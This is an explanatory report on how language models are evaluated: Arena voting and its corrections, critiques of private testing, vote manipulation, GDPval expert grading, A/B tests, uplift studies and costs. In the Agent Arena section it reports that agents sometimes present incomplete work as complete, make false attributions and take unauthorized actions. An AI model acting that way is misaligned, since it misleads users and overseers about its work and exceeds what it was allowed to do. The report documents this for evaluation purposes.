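Giving each model a single score also understates how often the stronger of two closely related models wins. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that, between two versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds of winning was 1.37 times what their scores implied. With this correction, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

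A likely reason is that related models give similar answers, so voters compare the few details that differ, and the better model usually wins on those. Unrelated models differ in many ways, which leaves more room for personal taste. Correcting for this effect barely changed the order of the ranking. The effect matters more to a company that wants to know how much better its new version is than the old one. Such a company should rely on direct votes between the two.

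Bradley–Terry scores also don't measure whether any of the answers were good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

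Chen and colleagues found the rise among people who voted repeatedly, so newcomers cannot explain all of it. It also persisted after they allowed for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. It probably happened because better models had raised people's expectations. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. This is an advantage of head-to-head comparisons, because raters' standards can rise without changing the ranking. Rising standards can change marks such as "acceptable" or "4 out of 5", so evaluators should not compare marks from different years unless raters have also judged some of the same answers in both years.

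### Corrections for style, position and company

Voters tend to reward long, neatly formatted answers. Arena can correct for this because, as Arena's *FAQ* points out, the Bradley–Terry method is easy to extend with additional features. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. In simplified form, the fit becomes

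log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The program estimates γ, the effect of style, from the same votes as the scores. If longer answers win more often across all models, γ accounts for that advantage, and the score of a model that writes long answers falls. Li and colleagues divide each style difference by the total for both answers. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

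Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, while small models such as GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. A rival voting site run by Scale AI also corrects for loading time, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

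The correction can go too far. An answer may be both longer and better because it sets out its reasoning. The fit cannot separate this extra length from padding, so it may penalize a model for being thorough. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomized trials that vary the style directly. Correcting for length and formatting also does not deal with confident answers that are wrong. In July 2026 Arena introduced a separate leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes (Arena, 2026).

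Arena made two more corrections after changing how it collects votes. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, with two randomly chosen models answering the next message. By the time Arena began counting these votes on 12 May, it had found two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

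Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. If the company advantage were worth 20 points (an invented figure), two equally good models would split the votes 53 to 47 whenever one of them came from the same company as the model in the earlier turns. The new term would account for that difference without changing either model's score. If Arena assigns the two sides at random, the left-side advantage affects all models about equally. The company advantage does not even out this way, so without a correction it would help the companies whose models people already chat with most.

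### Behavioural signals in Agent Arena

Since June 2026 Arena has ranked agents by a different method. An agent may spend a long session writing software or researching a question, so asking a visitor to compare two finished results is less practical. Arena (2026) assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. The first version of this leaderboard, Agent Arena, combined five signals:

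- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist.

For each signal, a model's score is its average result minus the average across all models. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the overall average is 62%, the model scores +8 points. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison because users cannot give their hardest tasks to a favourite model. Arena then averages each model's scores across the signals. In one week, people gave the agents 160,480 tasks. Code writing was the largest category, at 17.5%.

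Arena had difficulty choosing what to count. Its original measure of how well an agent responded to corrections gave no credit to a model that got everything right the first time, while a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the measure on 30 September to cover every turn it can judge. On 12 October it changed the measure of failed commands, which had the same flaw and had also counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. Many models moved in the ranking as a result, even though the models themselves were unchanged.

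Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as complete. If the user doesn't notice and approves the work, the task counts as a success. In October, Arena added an index of such failures, covering false claims of completion, false attribution and unauthorized actions.

### The charges in "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The most detailed criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the site's practices favoured a few large companies. The paper combines records of two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and they disclose that the project began with a complaint that one of those models was getting too few battles.

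Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is about private testing, which let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and publish only the best. In samples collected between January and March 2025, they traced 27 such variants to Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4. Another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

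Large developers also received more data. Google's models took part in an estimated 19.2% of battles and OpenAI's in 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Each battle gives a developer a sample of what voters ask, and some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues estimated the value of this data by training three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with a model judging in place of voters. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU did not rise (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%), which suggests the models had learned to handle Arena's kind of prompt rather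 than become more capable in general.

The last charge is about retired models. Arena's code listed 47 of them, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. Retiring models can also distort the scores of those that remain, because the Bradley–Terry method assumes that conditions stay the same, but Arena's conditions change. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model that Arena retired early would not benefit from the increase. In a simulation with four invented models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

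### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these claims and accepted some of the recommendations.

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private testing | An unstated policy let a few favoured developers test many variants | The policy has been public since March 2024 and any developer may test as many as capacity allows; Cohere tested nine in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI |
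| Gain from picking the best variant | Up to about 100 points in a simulation | The simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it fades |
| Two identical models | They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise |
| Data for open models | Fully open-source models received only 8.9% | Open models received 40.9% once Llama, Gemma and similar models are included |
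| Training on Arena data | It more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard | ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model judge, so the result does not apply to human votes |
| Unequal numbers of battles | Some developers' models appeared up to ten times as often as others' | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience |

The two sides mostly agree on the facts about the data for open models. The 8.9% refers to fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The objection about ArenaHard is correct, but the experiment is still a reason for concern because ArenaHard produces nearly the same ranking as the human votes, so a developer with enough Arena data could plausibly gain on both.

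Arena is also right that a 17-point difference between the two identical models is unremarkable, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But the example does show that a difference of a few places in the ranking can mean little.

### The best of 27

Part of the gain from private testing comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores. Each measured score is the true one plus a random error. If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high, because the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.

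The size of this effect in points depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 11 points, and the top scorer among 27 variants is rated about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes, the excess is about 13 points. The same rough method gives 14 points for Arena's case of 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to Arena's own estimate of 11.

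Luck alone therefore cannot produce a gain of 100 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent about that figure, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, points out that the simulated gain depended entirely on how widely the critics had assumed the scores would vary. But a gain of 13 to 22 points is enough to move a model up several places where scores are close.

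The part of the gain that comes from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model keeps 3,000 votes from private testing and gets another 3,000 after its release, that part falls by half. Real differences between variants remain. Cohere entered two versions of another model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, and they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. Some of that gap is probably luck, since the confidence intervals overlap again, but some may be real.

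A developer that uses votes to pick from 27 variants is selecting for whatever voters reward, including a confident tone, and its final score is not comparable with that of a competitor that entered one model. Arena reasonably argues that a good benchmark should help people find the best model, so it sees no problem with this selection when the variants really differ. Publishing the number of variants beside the score would let readers allow for the selection.

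### Llama 4 and the rules since

Another problem is that the model on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. Singh and colleagues cite the release of Llama 4 as evidence. When Meta released the models in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena ranking for one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version developers could download. The downloadable version ranked far lower once Arena had tested it.

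Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), closes much of that gap. A developer that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or withhold the score.

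Arena has adopted some of the critics' other proposals. It keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, if a model was first tested anonymously, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until it collects enough new votes. Arena had originally promised to do this only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel.

Arena has not adopted the two proposals that would have restricted private testing most. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, for example at three. Under the 2026 policy, developers can still test as many unreleased variants as the system can handle, withdraw them, and keep the results private. Arena also still gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. A reader who sees a new model at the top of the ranking therefore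 cannot tell how many variants its developer tried.

### Vote manipulation

Anyone can vote, so an attacker could also try to change the ranking with dishonest votes. Using an offline copy of the site without its defences, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this would take roughly a thousand votes. Some of Arena's developers took part in the research.

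The number of votes needed to move a model depends on its place in the ranking and how many votes it already has. Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. In one simulation, 557 votes were enough to push the top model into second place, although it had 14,514 genuine votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes, and 381 votes lifted the last-placed model by four places.

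These estimates make the small gaps between neighbouring models look even less meaningful. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which removing a handful of votes changed which model ranked first, so rankings can be fragile even when nobody votes dishonestly.

Arena already had several defences when the research began, including bot detection, limits on how often a person can vote, and a search for suspicious voters. It has since worked on adding logins and stronger tests that a visitor is human. Counting repeated prompts less, as Arena now does for the most common ones, also makes an attack harder. Because the site chooses the models at random, an attacker would have to submit far more prompts than votes, and Arena can watch for that unusual traffic.

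Each defence has drawbacks for honest users. Some people may behave differently once they have to log in, and a strict search for suspicious voters will exclude some genuine ones. Chiang and colleagues tested an early version of that search on 25 abnormal and 25 normal users. A cautious setting caught 13 abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user, while a stricter setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight. Huang and colleagues concluded that defences can make manipulation much more expensive but cannot rule it out, because an attacker with enough money could hire many real people to vote.

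## Private human evaluation: undisclosed prompts and chosen raters

In a private human evaluation, the evaluator chooses the raters and controls the prompts, whereas Arena cannot choose its voters and has little control over what they ask. Lambert (2024) wrote in *ChatBotArena* that control over who gives the judgments, and how, is the most important thing in any evaluation that collects human data, apart from the AI model itself.

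Private evaluation takes four main forms: a developer's side-by-side tests before a release, an outside firm's leaderboard that uses paid experts, expert grading of professional work, and A/B tests, which compare the behaviour of users given different versions of a product. The first three follow much the same steps.

### Prompts, raters and the scoring guide

The evaluator can sample prompts from real traffic, ask specialists to write them, or work through a list of uses to cover everything important. Slack, Wang and colleagues describe an early Scale AI method that used the last approach in *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They divided uses into ten categories, including coding, rewriting, open questions and harmless nonsense. They added work on long reference texts because Scale's business customers often needed it and some existing lists omitted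 it.

The mix of prompts can decide which model wins. Suppose a new model beats the old one on 60% of writing prompts but only 45% of coding prompts. If 70% of the prompts are about writing and 30% are about coding, its overall win rate is 55.5%. With those shares reversed, it is 49.5%.

Prompts also have to reveal differences between models. A lead on Meta's Llama alignment team said in 2024 that models had become so good that it was hard to find prompts that broke them or showed how they differed, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*. An evaluator who keeps only the prompts on which models differ needs fewer judgments, but the resulting win rate no longer reflects how the models compare in ordinary use.

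Raters need screening, instructions and supervision. OpenAI released a 16-page example of such instructions after it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2024 Lambert suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a new project should expect to throw out about a third of the human data it collects. That figure comes from collecting training data, and Lambert thought evaluation left a little more leeway.

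Software hides the models' names and puts each model's answer on the left in a random half of the comparisons. Arena found that its voters preferred the left-hand answer, so a model that always appeared there would have an advantage. Raters may still recognise a model by how it writes. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the files that graders saw in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work. OpenAI's models still tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers left these clues in place because removing them would have changed the work under test. Such clues matter most when the raters are a developer's own employees, who know its model well and may want it to win.

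The scoring guide explains what "better" means for each task. Slack and colleagues put accuracy first for classification, faithfulness to the source for summaries, and writing quality and creativity for stories. A good guide also covers awkward cases, such as how to compare a report that has the right total in a badly formatted table with one that has a wrong total in a well-formatted table. Without a rule, raters will weigh the error differently. Asking raters for written reasons shows whether they followed the guide.

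When raters disagree, the evaluator can add another rater, let the original raters discuss the case, or have a senior rater decide. An evaluator who keeps the original ratings can still distinguish a model that wins most prompts unanimously from one that wins them by two votes to one.

### The win rate and its uncertainty

Suppose raters compare a new model with an old one on 400 prompts, with one judgment per prompt. The new model wins 190, ties 80 and loses 130. There are three common ways to report this:

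- counting a tie as half a win gives (190 + 40)/400, or 57.5%
- leaving out the ties gives 190/320, or 59.4%
- counting "wins or ties" gives 270/400, or 67.5%.

Two equally good models would each score 50% by either of the first two methods. They would each score 60% by the third if a fifth of the comparisons were ties, so a "wins or ties" figure above 50% does not by itself mean a model is ahead.

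The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores (1, 0.5 or 0) divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Here it is 0.44/√400, or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 62%. The new model is probably better on prompts like these, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Three judgments per prompt provide less than three times the evidence of one, because judgments of the same two answers tend to agree. N judgments, with m per prompt and a correlation of ρ between two judgments of the same prompt, are equivalent to about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judgments. For example, 1,200 judgments with three per prompt and a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about 670 independent ones.

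A program can also estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate from all the judgments on those prompts. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates give the 95% confidence interval. The program has to redraw whole prompts, because redrawing only the judgments within each prompt would capture the uncertainty from the choice of raters but not from the choice of prompts, which may matter more.

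### Side-by-side tests before release

A developer usually compares a candidate model with its current model, an earlier candidate or a competitor's model. It often already has software for side-by-side comparisons, because developers also use them to collect training data. These comparisons supplement benchmarks. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture, laboratories work to improve scores on about 50 prioritized tests, then report scores on a selection of the public ones.

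Secrecy protects users' prompts and product plans and keeps the test out of other companies' training data. It also prevents outsiders from checking how many candidates the developer tried, whether the raters were its own staff, and whether it left out unfavourable results.

An honest internal test may not predict what other people will prefer. The Llama lead said the team knew its internal results were good but did not expect the model to rank so high on Arena. That team underestimated how its model would rank, but a developer could just as easily overestimate it. A developer's raters follow a guide that reflects its idea of a good answer, and it probably trained the model towards the same idea.

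### Scale AI's leaderboard and the sale of training data

An outside evaluator has less reason to favour one model and can compare products from competing companies. In 2024, Scale AI ran a leaderboard with undisclosed prompts and paid human raters. In early results, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked top for following instructions but behind other leading models on harder tasks. Keeping the prompts secret made it difficult for developers to train on them, but also kept outsiders from checking whether the prompts were sensible or the verdicts correct.

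Lambert, who writes Interconnects, considered the leaderboard better than Arena's overall score but saw a "clear conflict of interest", because Scale also sold training data to the developers it ranked. Scale recruits people, instructs them and pays them for a certain kind of answer, and its customers train their models to produce similar answers. If people with the same training and incentives then judge the leaderboard, they will probably prefer those models to ones trained on data from elsewhere, even if nobody involved in training the models has seen the prompts. Lambert thought this likely but did not measure it.

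Scale has described safeguards against other kinds of bias. Slack and colleagues have a model judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, and people decide the cases where the judge is uncertain. On Scale's older leaderboard for attacks, testers wrote most prompts without targeting a specific model. Neither these safeguards nor hiding the prompts addresses Lambert's objection, because the possible bias is in the raters' taste.

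Testing directly whether Scale's raters favor its customers' models would require a second panel of equally qualified raters who have never produced training data for Scale. If the customers' lead shrank when the new panel judged the same answers, the difference would be an estimate of the bias. Outsiders could interpret the result only if Scale also disclosed which developers were customers.

Scale's more recent comparisons reduce the influence of paid raters' taste. SEAL Showdown, described in a 2025 report, ranks models by users' votes, and the September 2026 comparison on cyber misuse used human-written prompts and a model as the judge. Scale, which sells data to developers, still decides how to rank the models.

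Other suppliers are in a similar position. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) ranks AI agents on 50 simulated tax cases, on a website that also offers training services and experts. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* tests models on professional tasks that Mercor built with its own experts and industry partners. Companies that don't sell training data also report results on such tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes independent comparisons of models, reported results on GDP.pdf, a Surge test of reasoning about professional documents, alongside the new version of its index. GDP.pdf grades answers against 1,275 criteria written by experts, so any bias would come from what those experts thought worth rewarding. Surge has published the data for its tax test, and Mercor has published the data for one of its tests. This lets outsiders look for such a bias, but it also lets developers train on the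 tasks.

### GDPval: experts grade professional work

OpenAI designed GDPval to measure how well models do work that people are paid for. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each, they chose high-earning occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital. The workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

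People with at least four years' experience in these occupations, and 14 on average, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants, after a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. Experts took about seven hours on average to complete a task. At least three people reviewed each one.

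OpenAI based the published scores on 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Each model did every task three times, and three graders from the occupation compared each result with the expert's version without knowing which was which. That makes nine judgments per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the 2025 paper, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. Fortune (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on 23 April, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 70.9%.

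| Model | Reported | Wins or ties against a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 paper | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The rise since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance, but the 1.9-point gap between the top two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, could be due to chance. If OpenAI still collects 1,980 judgments per model and all of them are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 points. If the nine judgments of each task always agreed, the margin would be about seven points. Comparing the two models task by task could narrow the margin, but the announcement gives only totals.

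A high win rate does not translate directly into saved time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took 404 minutes on average to do a task. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes on average, and its win rate was 39%. If an expert redoes the task whenever GPT-5 loses, the expected time is about 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. This estimate understates the saving because experts could have used many of the losing results, but it also ignores the harm from rare disastrous mistakes.

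### Why expert graders disagree

Pairs of GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one grader saw a tie and the other picked a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues thought this measure suited the three-step scale better than kappa. Graders who picked at random would agree about half the time. When OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated the model's work as better about 23% of the time. They rated it as bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the losses (catastrophic in about 3%), and as acceptable but weaker than the human version in most of the rest.

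Some of this disagreement is probably carelessness, but good experts also care about different things. Graders considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a grader who values presentation and one who checks every figure could reasonably prefer different models. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from an expert's, so expert panels will need more judgments to separate models as they improve.

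Model judges also disagree. In *Joules-to-GDP*, a 2026 paper that regraded GDPval tasks, three model judges were given the same scoring criteria, and any two gave exactly the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. Giving half credit for near-agreement would raise these figures, so they are not directly comparable with the human figure of 71%.

### What GDPval leaves out and what OpenAI published

GDPval's tasks are unusually self-contained. The request contains all the context, the model has one chance, and nobody has to ask a colleague or use a company's own software. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context for itself, as Hong and colleagues point out. This may help explain why none of the six models Hong tested at Epoch in November met the employee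 standard, although an earlier model had matched or beaten experts on 85% of GDPval comparisons. The two tests also set different standards, since work can beat one expert's version without being good enough for an employer.

OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for the 220 tasks and kept the other 1,100 private. Anyone can now rerun the published tasks, but developers can also train on them, which makes later scores harder to interpret. Outsiders still cannot check the expert verdicts behind the scores without hiring their own experts.

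Artificial Analysis uses the 220 tasks for a version called GDPval-AA. A panel of judges compares pairs of results to produce a rating like Arena's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported this rating in place of expert grades, with 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 for Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale, that gap means Fable 5 would win about 52% of the time. The rating does not measure how either model compares with a human expert. In September, the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had no row for either version of GDPval.

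### A/B tests on live users

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to two versions of a model and compares, for example, how often they approve an answer, ask again or return the next day. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the model version. Lambert called such tests the gold standard in 2024. The users bring real problems and know what they need, and most of them are not thinking about evaluation.

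A precise A/B test needs many users, so only a company with a popular product can run one. Suppose 40% of users normally return the next day. With 10,000 users on each version, a difference must exceed about 1.4 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. With 100,000 on each, the threshold falls to about 0.4 points. A developer can also A/B test only its own models. Lambert thought this limit made Arena valuable even to large companies, because Arena showed them which competitors their users might prefer.

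The main weakness is that users' behaviour may not reflect the quality of the answers. A long conversation may mean that the user is interested or that the model keeps misinterpreting the request. A user who believes a confident but wrong answer will leave satisfied, and the test will count that as a success. A company can reduce this problem by having experts check a sample of the conversations.

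Secrecy protects users' conversations, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which measures the company examined. If the company examines 20 unrelated measures at the usual 95% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference between identical versions. Arena's ranking of agents is a rare public example of a similar design, and Arena has at least announced when it changed its measures.

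### Controlled studies of human uplift

A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, such as internet search, and compare the results. This gives a better indication than red-teaming of whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because the comparison group shows what people could have done without it.

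Many of these results stay secret. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Nine were published, four were under review, and the teams did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Seven of the 16 examined worst-case misuse. Secrecy can keep dangerous details from attackers, but it often hides basic facts too. One interviewee complained that developers may not report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project.

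The studies are also hard to run well. The provider may update the model halfway through, and participants in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot. Participants also know whether they are using AI, so their expectations may affect the results. The median study had 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and success rates near 50%, an effect smaller than about 19 percentage points could easily be chance, so finding no uplift in a study of that size does not rule out a substantial one. Testing the next model requires new participants, and people may have become better at using AI by then.

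### How a private test leaks

Private prompts become less private each time someone uses them. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, which may store them. Raters also remember tasks, and some of them write training data. The evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to store the prompts or train on them, but outsiders cannot check whether the developer kept that promise.

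A test can also lose its value while its prompts stay secret. If a developer tries 20 equally good candidates on the 400-prompt test described earlier and keeps the highest scorer, luck will raise its score by about four points on average. The same happens when a developer enters several private variants on a public site. The developer can correct for this by retesting the winner on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

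Evaluators can slow the leak of prompts by replacing them regularly and keeping some in reserve for final checks. But a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so scores from different dates are no longer comparable. To compare older models with newer ones, the evaluator has to run the older models on the new prompts and have human raters judge their answers.

### What developers disclose

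OpenAI's recent publications show how little readers usually learn about private tests. The July announcement of GPT-5.6 reported 43.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on "Management Consulting Tasks (Internal)". The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported these results:

| Internal test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tasks | 50.0% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| Data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |

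The tables do not state the number of tasks, the standard for success, the margin of error, or whether people or models did the grading. The missing number of tasks matters most for the design result. If each task is pass or fail and each model had its own sample, OpenAI would need about 2,800 tasks per model to distinguish 50.0% from 47.4% with 95% confidence. Using the same tasks for both models could reduce that number, but a private set of a few hundred would probably still be too small.

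System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain more detail but seldom cover live tests. According to the GPT-5.5 card, its results come from offline evaluations except where noted (OpenAI, 2026). In an August update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change over time. The same table includes new results for several older models, so readers can compare scores within it. For human evaluations, a developer could disclose much more without revealing any prompts: the number and source of the prompts, how it chose the raters, how often they agreed, how it counted ties, and how many candidates it tested.

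## What the methods cost and what automation saves

Red-teaming, private human evaluation and crowdsourced labelling all depend on people's time, so one formula covers most of what they cost:

cost = items × raters per item × hours per judgment × hourly rate + set-up + checking

An item is an answer, or a pair of answers, that someone has to judge. Set-up includes recruiting raters, writing instructions and building the software. Checking includes reviewing the raters' work and replacing bad judgments.

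Suppose an evaluator has 500 answers, asks three people to judge each one, allows 15 minutes per judgment and pays $60 an hour. The judgments cost 500 × 3 × 0.25 × 60, or $22,500, before set-up and checking. At 10 cents each, the same 1,500 judgments cost $150.

These prices pay for different kinds of work. At $15 an hour, 10 cents pays for 24 seconds, which is enough time to see whether a model refused a request but not to check a table of figures. If a judgment takes 15 minutes, a payment of 10 cents comes to 40 cents an hour, and whoever runs the evaluation will mostly get guesses or answers from a chatbot.

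### Rates for crowds and specialists

Actual pay varies even more than the hourly rates in this example. Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label text. Zhang and colleagues looked for AI agents in online surveys that paid $1 each. The time per judgment also varies. GDPval's experts took more than an hour to compare two pieces of professional work.

| Rater and task | Pay | Time per judgment | Cost of 1,500 judgments |
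|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, one quick label | $0.10 per label (assumed) | Seconds | $150 |
| Crowd worker, a task paid like a short survey | $1 per task | Minutes | $1,500 |
| Skilled rater, careful reading | $60 an hour (assumed) | 15 minutes | $22,500 |
| Skilled rater, comparing professional work | $60 an hour (assumed) | 1 hour | $90,000 |
| Oncologist, careful reading | $500 an hour | 15 minutes | $187,500 |

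At $60 an hour, the 1,980 comparisons that OpenAI collected for each model in GDPval would cost about $119,000. Graders compare each model's work with work by experts, who spent about seven hours on each of the 220 tasks. The experts' time would add about $92,000, but OpenAI can reuse their work for every model it tests.

If evaluators have to discard a third of the judgments because the work is poor, as Lambert suggested for new projects that collect training data, they must pay for 2,250 to get 1,500 usable ones. This raises the cost of the $22,500 test to $33,750.

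Precision is expensive because halving the margin of error takes four times as many independent judgments. On a voting site, detecting a five-point gap between two models takes about 18,500 direct votes. Those would cost $1,850 at 10 cents each, or $277,500 at the skilled rater's rate of $15 each.

### Who pays for free public rankings

Visitors to voting sites rate models for free, but somebody still has to pay for the models' answers. Interconnects' *Evaluations* described who paid in early 2024. A non-profit maintained Chatbot Arena, with most of its funding from technology companies. The site paid to run models and got usage and votes in return, although the developer of an open model might first have to find someone to pay for the computing. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, paid to run its Open LLM Leaderboard because the ranking attracted more users to its platform.

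Arena now has private investors, but its visitors still contribute their prompts and time for free. Interconnects suggested that governments might pay for some tests, particularly those with hidden questions, because a trusted organization has to maintain and run them.

### Prizes and bounties

Competitions pay for results rather than hours. The 2025 competition on Gray Swan's platform awarded $171,800 for over 62,000 successful attacks, or about $2.77 each. The later one on indirect prompt injection awarded $40,000 for 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.63 each. An expert paid by the hour would be unlikely to match that cost per successful attack.

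But the prizes do not cover the organizers' work, the cost of running the models or the experts who heard appeals. Entrants also do much of the work for little pay. If each of the roughly 272,000 attempts in the later competition took two minutes, the entrants worked about 9,000 hours for an average of $4.40 an hour.

A sponsor pays a bounty only if someone breaks the defence. The simulated bank's $5,000 reward cost nothing because none of the 853 attacks at that level succeeded. A sponsor that expects no winner can therefore offer a large reward cheaply, but the reward also has to be worth an expert's time. Someone who charges $500 an hour and expects a 10% chance of winning $5,000 should spend no more than an hour trying. If the defence takes a week to break, that bounty will attract hobbyists and people who value the recognition.

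### Staff time and the burden on the tested company

Salaried staff do much of the work, so part of the cost never appears as a separate bill. Anthropic reported in 2023 that one of its best engineers spent an uninterrupted week implementing and testing BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Staff trusted it only after also comparing it with several similar benchmarks, and the whole effort took months. Creating BBQ had taken eight people about two person-years of work over six months.

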